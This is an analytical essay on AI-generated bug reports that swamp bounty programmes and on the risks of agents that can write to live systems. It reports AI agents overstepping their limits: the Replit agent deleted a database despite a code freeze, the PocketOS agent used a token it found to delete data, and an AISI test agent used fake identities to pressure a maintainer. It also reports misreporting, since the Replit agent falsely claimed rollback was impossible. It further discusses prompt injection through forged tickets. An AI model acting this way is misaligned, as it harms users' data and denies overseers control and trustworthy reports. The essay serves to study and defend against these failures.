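A cap on open reports is simple to enforce and doesn't require anyone to guess who used AI, but its strictness depends on how quickly the company closes reports. Suppose the limit is ten and Apple takes 50 days to close a report. A researcher can send ten reports at once and then about one every five days, so the last of 50 findings would wait about 200 days before the researcher could submit it. If Apple took twice as long over each report, the wait would double, however good the reports were.

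The limit also applies regardless of severity. Ten trivial reports can block a critical one, so a careful researcher would have to keep some slots free. Apple could reduce the risk by letting researchers withdraw a minor report to make room, or by accepting urgent reports above the limit. People would exaggerate severity to get around the limit, but Apple could restrict the exception to researchers with a good record.

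### Closing the programme

Google strengthened its requirements for reports in March, but on 1 October 2026 its open-source programme stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities, meaning flaws in software such as Go and Angular. Google's explanation, quoted in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026), was that automated submissions had risen sharply and "the vast majority" of them were invalid. *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026) points out that Google had spent much of the year promoting AI as a way to find bugs.

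The halt doesn't affect reports submitted before October, and Google may still accept flaws that affect its cloud products through another programme. Google also pays for security improvements to its open-source projects, so someone who can write a fix may still earn a reward, but people who can show a real flaw and not repair it have lost the most obvious way to earn one. Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027, so the halt may be temporary.

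Intel took the less drastic step of suspending its bounty, which had paid from $500 to $100,000, and opening an unpaid programme in its place, according to Phoronix's *Intel Appears To End Its Bug Bounty Program*. Intel gave no official reason, so the link to AI reports is only Phoronix's guess. People can still report flaws through the unpaid programme, but professional researchers may prefer to work where they can get paid.

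curl's closure in July 2026 was the strictest of all while it lasted. The team wouldn't look at vulnerability reports sent through HackerOne or by e-mail, however serious. Only customers with paid support contracts could still get help. Asked what would happen in an emergency, Stenberg answered that the team would read about it in August. The quiet first week after reopening suggests that many people hadn't saved up their findings. They may have given up, or sent them elsewhere.

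### Handling reports in public

On 26 October 2026 curl began asking people to report LOW and MEDIUM vulnerabilities as public issues on GitHub. Only HIGH and CRITICAL ones stay private on HackerOne. Reporters who aren't sure of the severity can still start on HackerOne, and if the team decides the flaw is minor, it publishes the report and asks them to resubmit it on GitHub. The change affects most submissions, since in recent years the team could quickly rate over 90% of them below HIGH.

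Stenberg hopes more people will share the work on each report by helping to judge the claim, test the fix and look for related mistakes before the release, though he doesn't expect each report to take less work overall. Reporters can also see whether someone has already described the same flaw.

Attackers can read the reports too. curl usually releases a new version every eight weeks, so they might know about a flaw for most of that time before ordinary users get the fix. Some of this risk already existed, because curl published fixes for less serious flaws as soon as they were ready. But a public report makes a flaw easier to notice than a published fix does, and it appears earlier.

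Somebody could also post a HIGH-severity flaw in public by mistake. Stenberg considers this unlikely because reporters almost never understate what they have found. His view is reasonable after years of inflated claims, but a flaw can look minor until someone else works out how to exploit it.

The rule may discourage people who don't want to expose users before a fix is ready. Otherwise, it shouldn't keep out many true reports, since it requires no money, reputation or identity document. Within two weeks, curl was using the new process for the findings from Anthropic's scanner. Two weeks is too short to tell whether outsiders will do enough of the work to relieve the maintainers.

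Linux now directs AI-found bugs away from its private security list, for reasons that overlap with curl's. Torvalds wrote in May that anyone who finds a bug with AI should assume others have found it too, and he asked them to read the documentation and write a patch before reporting it. Secrecy protects users less when many people already know about a bug. But Linux's rule depends on how someone found the bug, whereas curl decides by severity. An unusual and serious vulnerability could become public too early just because its finder used AI, and people can avoid the rule by hiding their use of AI.

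Google is also making more reports public. Its main reward programme now receives 15 times as many duplicates as in 2023, and the average report is three times as long, according to Google's *Expanding Transparency*. Google will publish reports on its website if they are submitted from 1 December 2026 and earn at least $10,000, but no sooner than 30 days after the flaw is fixed. It hopes that researchers and AI agents will learn from them. Google will publish only successful reports, whereas curl also publishes the ones it rejects, with its reasons.

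## How write access turns a false finding into a wrong change

The rules that curl, GitHub and Google tightened govern what outsiders can send to a project, so they don't cover a company's own AI agent. If a company lets its agent change code or disable a password as well as report problems, the agent can act on a false finding and alter a system that people depend on before any engineer has checked the finding.

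### From reading code to deleting data

The table lists common permissions, roughly in order of how hard a mistake is to undo. The table and the example after it come from reasoning about how software teams usually build their systems, not from observed cases.

| Permission | Who could catch a false finding | How hard the action is to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Read the code | The person who asked the agent | Nothing to undo |
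| File a ticket | Whoever triages the queue | Easy to close, but nobody gets the reading time back |
| Open a pull request | Automatic tests and a reviewer | Easy to close |
| Merge | Automatic tests, then whoever next works on that code | Easy at first, harder once other changes depend on it |
| Deploy | Monitoring and users | Minutes to restore the old version, but the effects may remain |
| Revoke credentials | Alarms from programs that lose access | Minutes to issue a new password, longer to distribute it |
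| Delete data | Often nobody, until someone needs the data | Impossible without a backup |

Suppose a company runs a photo service, and its agent reports that a function called `dump_session` writes the database password to a log file that customers can download. The function doesn't exist. The service keeps a log, but customers can't download it, and it has never contained a password.

If the agent can only read code, it reports this to the engineer who started it. She searches for `dump_session`, finds nothing and moves on within a few minutes.

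If the agent has permission to file tickets, it puts the same claim in the security team's queue, marked critical. The engineer who picks up the ticket didn't ask for it and may not know which of the company's hundreds of code repositories should contain the function, so a failed search in one of them is no longer enough to disprove the claim.

The agent has to change some code to open a pull request. The function it was supposed to repair doesn't exist, so it edits the nearest real code, which writes the log, and removes a line that records which account opened each database session. The automatic tests pass because none of them check the log's contents. The reviewer sees a small, tidy change that removes information from a log for security reasons, so approving it seems cautious.

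Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents make needless edits, but a needless edit doesn't always break anything. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) randomly told two models that correct work had failed verification, and about 98% of the resulting repair attempts left the work passing its tests. However, the false alarm was only "verification failed". A false ticket also includes an invented explanation and a recommended fix, which could mislead an agent more. Tests also can't detect a missing log line that no test checks for.

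If the agent can merge its own change, no reviewer sees it first. Git keeps the old version, so an engineer who noticed the mistake the same day could undo the change in minutes. A month later, other work may depend on the new code, and undoing the change could break that work.

Cuadron and Gupta measured what happens when agents build on their own unnoticed mistakes. They gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests, drawn from the histories of 140 open-source projects. Each request started from the code the previous one had left, and nobody told the agents when their work failed the hidden tests. GPT-6 Astra completed 94% of requests that built on no failed ones, and only 69% of those that built on three or more. Requests that follow a failure tend to be harder anyway, but across the models, the same requests failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often when they started from the human developers'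 code. The agents eventually fixed only 14% to 33% of the test failures.

After deployment, the company can quickly restore the old version once it notices the mistake, but it can't recover the log lines that the service failed to write in the meantime. Three weeks later, somebody investigating a suspicious login would find no record of the account responsible.

Because the finding describes a leaked password, the agent also has a reason to revoke that password. Every program that still uses it then loses access to the database, and customers can't open their photos. Alarms would go off within minutes, but only after the service had failed. Companies have a good reason to automate revocation, since a password that really has leaked should be revoked at once, but an invented leak would trigger the same automation.

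Finally, the agent deletes the log files because they supposedly contain the password. If there is no backup, engineers lose the logs and the easiest way to show that the finding was false, which was to open the files and see that they contained no password.

An agent doesn't need every permission on the list to cause this kind of damage. One that helps run live systems may be able to revoke a password but not edit code. If it revokes a password because of a false finding, no test or code review will catch the mistake before it causes an outage.

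### How losses grow with the number of agents

The expected loss from false findings is roughly

*L* = *N* × *f* × *u* × *c*

where *N* is the number of runs, *f* the share of runs that produce a false finding, *u* the share of false findings that people or programs act on without checking, and *c* the average cost of each one acted on.

Suppose agents make 10,000 runs and 1% of them, or 100, produce a false finding. If the agents can only file tickets, all 100 reach the queue because nobody checks them first. At four hours each, they take engineers 400 hours. If the agents can delete data instead, and safeguards stop 99 of the 100 deletions, one still goes through. If that data takes more than 400 hours to rebuild, the single deletion takes more time than all the tickets.

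In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* puts the number at over 30,000. Neither article gives a rate of false tickets, but if each agent filed one every 1,000 days, a rate invented for illustration, engineers would get 30 a day. At Robinson's two to eight hours each, checking them would take 60 to 240 hours, or the whole working day of about 8 to 30 people.

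Any one of those agents would look excellent. Its user would see a false ticket about once in three years, and a company that tested a single agent for 100 days would have a 90% chance of seeing none. The company would notice the problem only after it had thousands of agents running.

The result depends heavily on the hours spent per ticket. Tencent's developers needed ten minutes for each alarm from an older scanner. At that rate, the same 30 tickets would take five hours a day, which a company could manage.

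The formula gives an average, and false findings probably wouldn't arrive evenly. Agents that run on the same model are likely to misread the same code in the same way, so an update to the model could produce hundreds of false tickets in a day after weeks with hardly any. A burst of tickets might be easier to handle than a steady flow, because an engineer who has disproved one can close the rest quickly. A burst of false findings would be much worse if the agents could revoke passwords, since many services could fail at once.

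### Why a second AI reviewer may add little

Having a second AI model review findings can catch more of the false ones before anybody acts on them. If each model is wrong 5% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both are wrong in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases. But a reviewer that shares the first model's mistakes will approve nearly all of them, so both will still be wrong in nearly 5% of cases.

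Most pairs of models make partly correlated errors. If both models have an error rate *p* and their errors have correlation *ρ* (0 for unrelated errors, 1 for identical ones), the probability that both are wrong is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this correlation for AI models that had to pick the better of two answers. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. If two models had that correlation and each made errors in 5% of cases, both would be wrong in 2.9% of cases. A review by the second model would then remove about two-fifths of the first model's errors, compared with 95% if their errors were independent. Choosing between answers is a different task from judging vulnerabilities, so the correlation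 for security findings could be higher or lower.

Buying the second model from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even across developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Even a different kind of judge may make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by a decision model.

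A weaker reviewer would be more independent but less accurate. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small, freely downloadable ones, but the small models were right only 66% of the time. If one of them reviewed a model with a 5% error rate, both would be wrong in about 2.4% of cases, slightly less often than if the reviewer were a second leading model. But if the small model made errors equally often on true and false findings, it would also reject about a third of the true ones.

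Cuadron and Gupta had ten models review 2,180 finished pieces of code, half of them wrong. The models' verdicts were right 53% of the time. Seven models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The other three were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

A smaller experiment had more favourable results. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the pieces found 42.7% of the errors, and replacing one of those reviews with one by GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well, though, so the improvement may have come from using a better model rather than from combining two. Finding more errors is also different from rejecting false findings, and a team that simply pools two reviewers' findings will get the false alarms of both.

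Having the reviewer run the code seems to help more. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Claude models reviewed proposed fixes, and 216 of their 232 rejections included a reproduction, such as a command and its result. The models rejected correct fixes 27 times, but only one of those rejections described a defect that didn't occur, and two more couldn't be verified. In 18 cases the defect was real and the project's official fix had it too. These reviewers therefore rarely invented defects, though an engineer would still have had to decide which of the real ones mattered. Two models with the same blind spot could still choose the same misleading test, but the result of running it wouldn't depend on whether they agreed.

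A reviewer is also less independent if it sees an earlier verdict, which Shahriar and colleagues found can sway it. Song describes one of his earlier pilots, in which reviewing models could read the previous stage's conclusions and always agreed with them. It therefore seems wise to give the second model the claim and the code without the first model's verdict or argument.

*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) counts tens of thousands of cases in which one company's AI product reviewed a pull request from another company's, and the number grew rapidly over 2025. The paper did not assess whether the reviews were right. Public records rarely show which model a product uses, so a team that buys a second product for an independent opinion may unknowingly get the same model.

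### How one agent's ticket becomes another's instruction

A company might use one agent to look for flaws and another to fix whatever is in the queue. The second agent is a language model that processes the ticket and the company's instructions as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish a claim it should check from an order it should follow. If the ticket recommends removing the session line and revoking the password, the second agent may do both without checking the finding.

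Any doubts the first agent had tend not to reach the second. The first agent may have failed several times to confirm the leak before concluding that it existed, but the ticket contains only the conclusion, and the second agent starts a new conversation with no memory of the earlier one. When the second agent finishes, it records in the project's history that it fixed a leak in `dump_session`. A third agent that later looks for similar leaks will find both a ticket and a fix, and an engineer could easily take them for two confirmations of the same flaw, although both come from the same false finding.

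After an agent acts on a false finding, somebody has to close the ticket, reverse the change, correct the history and stop any agent that is still working from the change or the history. Cuadron and Gupta recommend sending the result of an outside check directly to the agent that did the work, because the result may otherwise reach only the agent that delegated the task.

Outsiders can exploit the same weakness. Many projects accept tickets from the public, and an agent that takes its instructions from tickets will also read forged ones. The forger doesn't need write access, because the agent already has it. This is a form of prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that an AI system will read. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, warn that it threatens agents that work interactively with a user as well as fully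 autonomous ones. Ding and colleagues add that an attacker could write a false report about the kinds of flaw that automatic checks handle worst, or one designed to waste as much computing time as possible.

A company could limit an agent working on a ticket to whatever the ticket's author has permission to do. If a stranger can only comment, the agent handling the stranger's ticket could only comment. This would stop most forged instructions from having any effect, but it would also prevent the agent from independently fixing real bugs that the public reports, which is a large part of why a company would want such an agent.

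### Reproducing a finding before filing it

Trying to reproduce each finding weeds out some false ones before they take up anyone's time. This worked well for Liu and colleagues, who had a person rerun every reproducer before submitting a report. An agent could rerun the reproducers itself, but agents sometimes misreport the results of their checks, so a separate program should run the script and record what happened.

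Ding and colleagues propose running several automatic checks on the model's findings and showing engineers only those that pass at least two independent checks. A static analyser such as CodeQL would first examine the code without running it. A fuzzer would then run the claimed attack with many variations of its input. A symbolic executor would work out mathematically whether any input could reach the supposed flaw.

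Each of these tools has gaps. CodeQL can confirm some claims but can't reliably refute complicated ones. Fuzzers work poorly when a program reacts only to very specific input, and a fuzzer may never reach the relevant code if the model made a mistake in the program that connects the fuzzer to it. A symbolic executor often can't finish on a large program, because the number of paths it has to consider grows exponentially with the number of branches. A strict rule that accepts only findings the tools confirm would therefore discard some true ones.

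For those, Ding and colleagues suggest scoring how much of a claim is backed by concrete evidence. A claimed memory flaw might depend on four conditions: an outsider controls the input, the input reaches the dangerous code without an effective check, realistic conditions can trigger that code, and the space reserved for the input is too small. A report with evidence for two of the four would score 0.5. The score shows the engineer where to start looking, but it measures whether evidence is present, not whether it is correct, so an agent that invents a line number could still score well.

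The company also has to give the agent a safe place to test. If the agent uses the live database to prove that an attacker could delete customers' photos, it may delete them itself.

### Limiting how many tickets agents can file

GitHub's cap on trial reports and Apple's cap on open ones apply to outside researchers, so they are only indirect evidence about agents. A limit for each agent would do little in a large company, because 30,000 agents limited to one ticket a day could still file 30,000 tickets a day. The limit has to apply to the whole queue, and its size should depend on how many tickets the engineers can check.

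That makes the agents compete for places, so something has to rank their findings. If an AI model ranks them by severity, an invented critical flaw will rank above a real minor one. The company could reserve some places for findings with a working reproducer and let an engineer admit urgent ones above the limit. A full queue would also alert the team when a model update or a forged ticket had caused many similar findings.

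### Keeping the agent that reads away from the power to write

A company can split the work so that the agent reading code and tickets can't change anything. The agent passes its finding to a second program that can make changes but accepts only a fixed set of details, such as a file, a line number and a reproducer. The second program reruns the reproducer and refuses the request if the bug doesn't appear. An instruction in a ticket to revoke a password would have no effect, because the second program has no field for such a request.

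Happe and colleagues support the principle behind this, arguing that designers should build limits into the system so that a harmful operation needs a person's explicit authorisation and safety doesn't depend on the operator's good intentions. Their argument is ethical and doesn't measure how many mistakes such limits prevent. Separating the two programs also makes repairs slower, because the second can't use anything the first learned that doesn't fit the form. The separation won't help if the second program is another language model that accepts whatever the reproducer appears to prove.

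### Human approval and the problem of habit

People stop some bad changes. *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (2026) found that problems with testing, security and build settings were more likely to block a merge than complaints about style or documentation. But approval works only if people can see what they are approving. Happe and colleagues point out that an agent may carry out many hidden steps after a user assigns a task. Somebody who approves "fix the password leak" may not realise that this includes revoking the password. They also regard approval as protection against accidents but not malice, since a person who intends harm will click yes.

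The main objection is that people approve by habit. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, argues that as agents write code faster, the queue for human review grows and review becomes "a formality performed under time pressure". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review is already the main constraint on Anthropic's programming. The position paper doesn't measure how often reviewers approve without reading, but simple arithmetic supports its argument. An engineer who spends an eight-hour day reviewing ten requests has 48 minutes for each. With 200 requests, that falls to less than two and a half minutes. Approving without looking becomes a habit because, if nearly all of the 200 are sound, it almost always turns out fine.

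The paper proposes letting agents take over the reviewing. Cuadron and Gupta's results are a strong reason not to do that yet, at least with agents that give a verdict without showing a reproduction.

A better response is to ask people for fewer and more important decisions. At Anthropic, according to Mint, an automatic monitor checks every agent action before execution and blocked about one in 47,000 in August. Out of more than a billion decisions that month, that is over 21,000 blocked actions. A second system flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for more automatic review, and about 50 cases a week reach a person. Fifty cases are few enough to read properly, but this only works if the automatic systems pick the right ones. The monitoring is meant to catch threats, so it may miss an agent that files a false ticket by mistake or submits a harmless-looking fix.

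### Staged and reversible changes

Staging changes and keeping them reversible limits the damage from mistakes that everyone misses. Cuadron and Gupta found that once an agent had repaired a mistake, it failed the next request no more often than if it had never made the mistake. They advise users to check each piece of work before asking for anything that builds on it. But the extra repair round raised by 3 to 9 percentage points the share of chains in which something that had worked stopped working. For the two models they tested this on, naming the failing tests once achieved about as much as three rounds of saying only that verification had failed.

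A company can release a change to 1% of its servers first and extend it only if nothing goes wrong. This catches crashes and sudden errors, but it would miss losses that set off no alarm, such as the missing log line in the photo service, even after the change reached every server.

Passwords need different treatment from data. If an agent suspects that a password has leaked, it could disable the password but let only a person delete it, so that an engineer can restore it within minutes. The service that uses the password would still fail until then. Requiring approval before the agent disables the password would prevent that failure, but if the leak were real, an attacker could use the password until somebody responded. Which risk is worse depends on what the password protects, so the company should decide in advance, for each password, whether the agent needs approval.

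Deletion is rarely that urgent, so instead of deleting a file, the agent could move it to a store it has no permission to empty, where it would stay for 30 days. The company would have to pay for the storage and protect any secrets the files really contained. But in the photo service, the log would still be there when an engineer finally went to look for the password.

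## Incidents involving agents that could write to live systems

There appears to be no public case, documented in enough detail for outsiders to check, of an AI agent inventing a vulnerability or other fault and then changing a live system because of it. The example of the photo service and its imaginary `dump_session` function is hypothetical. Companies may have had such cases and kept them private.

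*AI Agent Outage Exposes Systemic Testing Gaps* reports that an agent monitoring a live system mistook a scheduled batch job for an anomaly. The agent reportedly gave the job a score of 0.87, above its threshold of 0.75 for taking action, and rolled the system back, causing a four-hour outage. The article doesn't name the company, and it appeared on a website whose address suggests sports betting, so the story is not reliable evidence until somebody confirms it.

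Six better-documented incidents each match part of the pattern. In the table, "false belief" means a wrong claim that the agent or program stated or acted on.

| Incident | False belief | Permission | Missing check | Damage | Who gives the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | That deleted data couldn't be restored; perhaps also that empty query results meant a fault | Change the live database | Separate test and live databases | Over 2,400 records deleted, later recovered | The user; Replit confirmed the deletion |
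| AWS and its Kiro tool, December 2025 | Not known | Same as the engineer's | A second person's approval | One cost-reporting service down, reportedly for 13 hours | Press, citing unnamed sources; Amazon disputes the cause |
| Meta, March 2026 | Wrong technical advice, details unpublished | Post on an internal forum | Testing the advice before using it | Staff could see restricted data for almost two hours | Press, citing internal documents; Meta confirmed it |
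| Amazon's shop, reported March 2026 | That an outdated wiki page was still correct | Give advice | A limit on how far one mistake could spread | Part of a series of outages, size not stated | Amazon, replying to the press |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Perhaps that deleting a storage volume was a safe repair | Everything in the hosting account, through a token it found | A delay before deletion | Live database deleted, later recovered | The founder and the hosting company |
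| Google Cloud and Railway, May 2026 | That Railway's account should be suspended | Suspend accounts | Not known | About eight hours offline | Railway; Google gave no public reason |

The table includes the last incident because an automated system took a drastic action by mistake, though there is no evidence that AI was involved.

### Bad advice that engineers followed

In March 2026 a Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum. A software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it, and the agent posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours some Meta staff could see company and user data they weren't authorised to see. The Information broke the story, using internal messages and an incident report.

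Meta's spokesperson said that nobody had mishandled user data and that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question", according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026). So the agent could write to a forum, but a person made the change that exposed the data. OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press articles, leaves out that person and attributes the exposure to an agent that gave bad advice and "acted without approval".

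The spokesperson also said that the reply carried a notice that it came from a bot, and that the employee's response showed they knew this. Meta defended the agent on these grounds, but they also suggest that labelling AI output doesn't make people check it. In ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, said the agent hadn't needed privileged access and "just needed a human to trust its output". An agent that can only file tickets could do the same damage if an engineer treated its tickets as instructions.

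Meta hasn't published the question, the advice or the change the employee made. If the agent blamed a fault that didn't exist, this incident would be very close to the missing case, except that a person made the change. But the agent may equally have given a poor answer to a setup question.

Amazon has described a similar chain of events in its online shop. In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that a document prepared for an internal meeting about recent outages had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that somebody deleted the reference before the meeting (as relayed by Fortune, 2026). The newspaper saw both versions, so there is little reason to doubt the deletion. Somebody may have deleted the reference out of embarrassment or because the first draft was wrong.

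Amazon replied that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had "inferred from an outdated internal wiki", and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have. Amazon didn't say which outage this was or how long it lasted.

By Amazon's own account, an engineer's reliance on a false claim from an AI tool contributed to an outage. Amazon nevertheless says the cause was "unrelated to AI", which I think is too strong. The outage required the tool's advice as well as the engineer's error and the weak limits on that error's effects. The advice came from a real wiki page, unlike a finding that cites a function that doesn't exist. An engineer who looked up the source would have found support for the advice, and only a comparison with the current system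 would have exposed the mistake.

### Two deleted databases that people got back

Replit offers an AI agent that builds apps from users' descriptions. In July 2025, the agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. Lemkin had been using Replit for nine days. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change, and had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the data were real but the app was a demo, and that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

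SaaStr writes that the agent "panicked" when its database queries returned no results, and then ran destructive commands. If so, the agent may have treated an empty result as a fault that needed repair, which would make this the closest of the six incidents to the missing case. But this explanation probably comes at least partly from the agent, which told Lemkin other things that were false. Nobody has published the commands and query results that would confirm or refute it.

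The agent also said that a database rollback wouldn't work because it had destroyed every version. Lemkin then recovered the data himself (Fortune, 2025). SaaStr calls the agent's statement a lie, but also says that the agent couldn't read Replit's documentation about backups, so it may have lacked the information to tell whether recovery was possible. Either way, the false statement could have done more harm than the deletion, because if Lemkin had believed it, he would have given up on data he could restore.

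Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. At the time, Replit used the same database for testing and live use, and it then began to separate the two. Replit now says that its agent can't modify the live database, but the agent can still affect it indirectly. When a user publishes an app, Replit applies any structural changes from the test database to the live one, including deleted tables, so a user who publishes without checking those changes might still lose data.

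In April 2026 another agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car-rental companies. The founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database and its backups in a single request to Railway, the company that hosted them. The agent had found a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*. It used a token, a kind of password for programs, that it had found on the user's machine.

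The Verge recommends caution because some of the details come from the chatbot. Crane writes in the subtitle that the agent "Confessed in Writing", but a model writes an explanation of its actions afterward, and it may not match what led to them. Railway's account is better evidence, at least for the deletion itself. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab shows the request and explains why Railway's systems accepted it. He also says that nobody had told the agent to delete a database, though Railway presumably had to take its customer's word for that.

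Railway already had a safeguard that would have helped, a 48-hour window to undo a volume deletion, but it covered only deletions made through the website. Deletions made through the API were immediate. The token also gave access to the customer's entire account, although Railway offered narrower ones. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's design hadn't made it obvious which kind to choose. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to API deletions, and Tom's Hardware reads Railway's post as an admission of some responsibility.

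After the deletion, the backups looked unavailable on Railway's website, so Crane had good reason to think they were gone too, but Railway recovered all the data. In both cases the first account of the damage was too pessimistic, once because an agent was wrong about backups and once because a website was misleading. Even a temporary loss can be serious, though, since Crane says some rental companies can't operate at all without PocketOS.

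### The AWS interruption and Amazon's reply

Amazon and the *Financial Times* also disagree about an interruption in December 2025 at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* describes the newspaper's account, which cited four people familiar with the matter. In that account, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make certain changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system that customers used was down for 13 hours.

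A spokesperson confirmed to Reuters that a cost-management feature had suffered an outage. Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and said that the outage affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. These statements don't contradict the newspaper's account, because an outage can last 13 hours and still be minor.

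The disagreement is mostly about the cause. Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. It called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, arguing that any developer tool or a person working by hand could have caused the same problem. Any of them could have deleted the environment with those permissions, but an ordinary script would have done so only if somebody had written that command into it. If the newspaper's sources are right, Kiro selected the deletion itself, so the incident depended on both the permissions and what the tool did with them.

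After the incident, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The rule shows that AWS thought a check had been missing, but it is weak evidence about who or what was to blame. The Decoder thinks the rule fits badly with Amazon's claim of user error. I disagree, because peer review is a sensible remedy for a user's mistake as well as for an AI tool's.

More importantly, nobody has said publicly what Kiro was trying to fix. Information Age describes the deletion as Kiro's chosen way of fixing an issue in a live environment. The issue may have been real and the deletion a bad fix, but if Kiro misdiagnosed a healthy system, this would be the missing case of an agent acting on a problem that didn't exist. AWS wrote an internal report but never made it public, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

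AWS employees also told the *Financial Times* about a second outage, involving another tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon first said the incident hadn't affected a customer-facing AWS service, and later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both replies could be accurate if the problem stayed inside the company. The table omits this incident because there isn't enough detail.

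### An automated suspension with no published reason

A few weeks later, on 19 May 2026, Google Cloud suspended the account of Railway, which had hosted PocketOS's database (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026, *Incident Report*). Railway says Google flagged the account incorrectly, in an automated action that affected many other accounts. InfoQ (2026) reported that Google had not publicly explained the action.

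Cloud companies do suspend accounts automatically when they suspect fraud or abuse, so a false security alarm is one possible explanation. A faulty check for unpaid bills is another. As long as Google's reason is unknown, the incident can't count as an automated response to a false vulnerability report, whether or not AI was involved.

The Railway outage shows that a quick reversal may not help much. Google restored access to Railway's account within seven minutes of the company's emergency request, but full service took about eight hours to return (webhosting.today, 2026). Customers' programs on AWS and on Railway's own machines kept running, but Railway directed traffic to them through systems at Google, so users couldn't reach them once Railway's saved network routes expired. A similar delay could occur after someone restores a wrongly revoked password.

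### Agents that reached outside projects

In two other cases, an AI system reached people or projects outside the organisation running it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported in August 2026 that a test agent had used fake identities to press a real maintainer to accept malicious code. Support from several accounts would normally give a maintainer some reassurance about a change, but it should give none if one agent controls them all.

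OpenAI reported in July 2026 that one of its models had posted publicly on GitHub against its instructions. Even a post like this is visible to strangers, who may act on it.

Although neither case reportedly began with an invented flaw, both are relevant because an agent affected outsiders who hadn't agreed to deal with it. The same happens when an agent files a false report with a volunteer project.

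### False beliefs and exceeded instructions

These incidents involve two kinds of failure, though press accounts tend to call all of the agents "rogue". An agent can act on a false belief about the system, even if it does only what people have asked, or it can exceed its instructions by doing something nobody authorised, even if everything it believes is true.

To separate false beliefs from disobedience as causes of an incident, it helps to ask whether the agent's action would have been acceptable if its claim had been true. If so, the false belief was the problem. It also helps to ask whether the damage would still have happened if the agent had followed its instructions, in which case better obedience wouldn't have helped.

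The incident in Amazon's shop is the clearest case of damage from a false belief, because the tool's advice would have been fine if the wiki had been up to date, and nothing suggests that the tool did anything except answer a question. Lemkin's case is nearly the opposite, because he had forbidden all changes, and even a correct diagnosis of a broken database wouldn't have justified touching it. The agent's later claim about backups was a false belief, but the data was already gone by then.

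Meta's agent posted advice without approval, and the advice was wrong. The wrong advice looks like the main cause of the harm, since accurate advice would probably have done none, even if posted without approval. The unauthorised post removed one chance to catch the mistake. If the agent had shown the advice only to the engineer who asked for it, the engineer might have spotted the mistake, or might have passed it on. The Verge notes that it isn't clear whether the engineer had meant to post the answer anyway.

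At PocketOS, the credential mismatch seems to have been real, and the agent exceeded its task by deleting a volume to deal with it. It may also have had a false belief about what the volume contained. Abdelwahab says agents often can't tell a live system from a test copy, but he is describing agents in general. Classifying the Kiro incident would require knowing what the engineers had asked for. In Google's case, the suspension was apparently a misclassification, and the software may have worked as its designers intended.

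The two kinds of failure need different safeguards. Tighter permissions would have stopped the PocketOS agent's deletion. A second program trying to reproduce the agent's finding would presumably have confirmed the mismatch and let the repair go ahead. At Meta, the agent never used permissions on live systems, so tightening them would have made no difference, but testing the advice might have prevented the exposure.

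Lemkin told the agent eleven times not to change anything, but these instructions did not remove its access to the database. SaaStr writes that a real code freeze was impossible to enforce on Replit at the time, and doubts that the planning-only mode Replit announced afterwards truly enforces one. A lock on the database would have blocked changes whether or not the agent followed its instructions.

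The missing case is one in which an agent acts on a false conclusion while staying within its permissions. For example, an agent told to fix security problems might identify one that doesn't exist and make changes to fix it. This would be harder to notice than the deletions because the agent would not have broken any rule.

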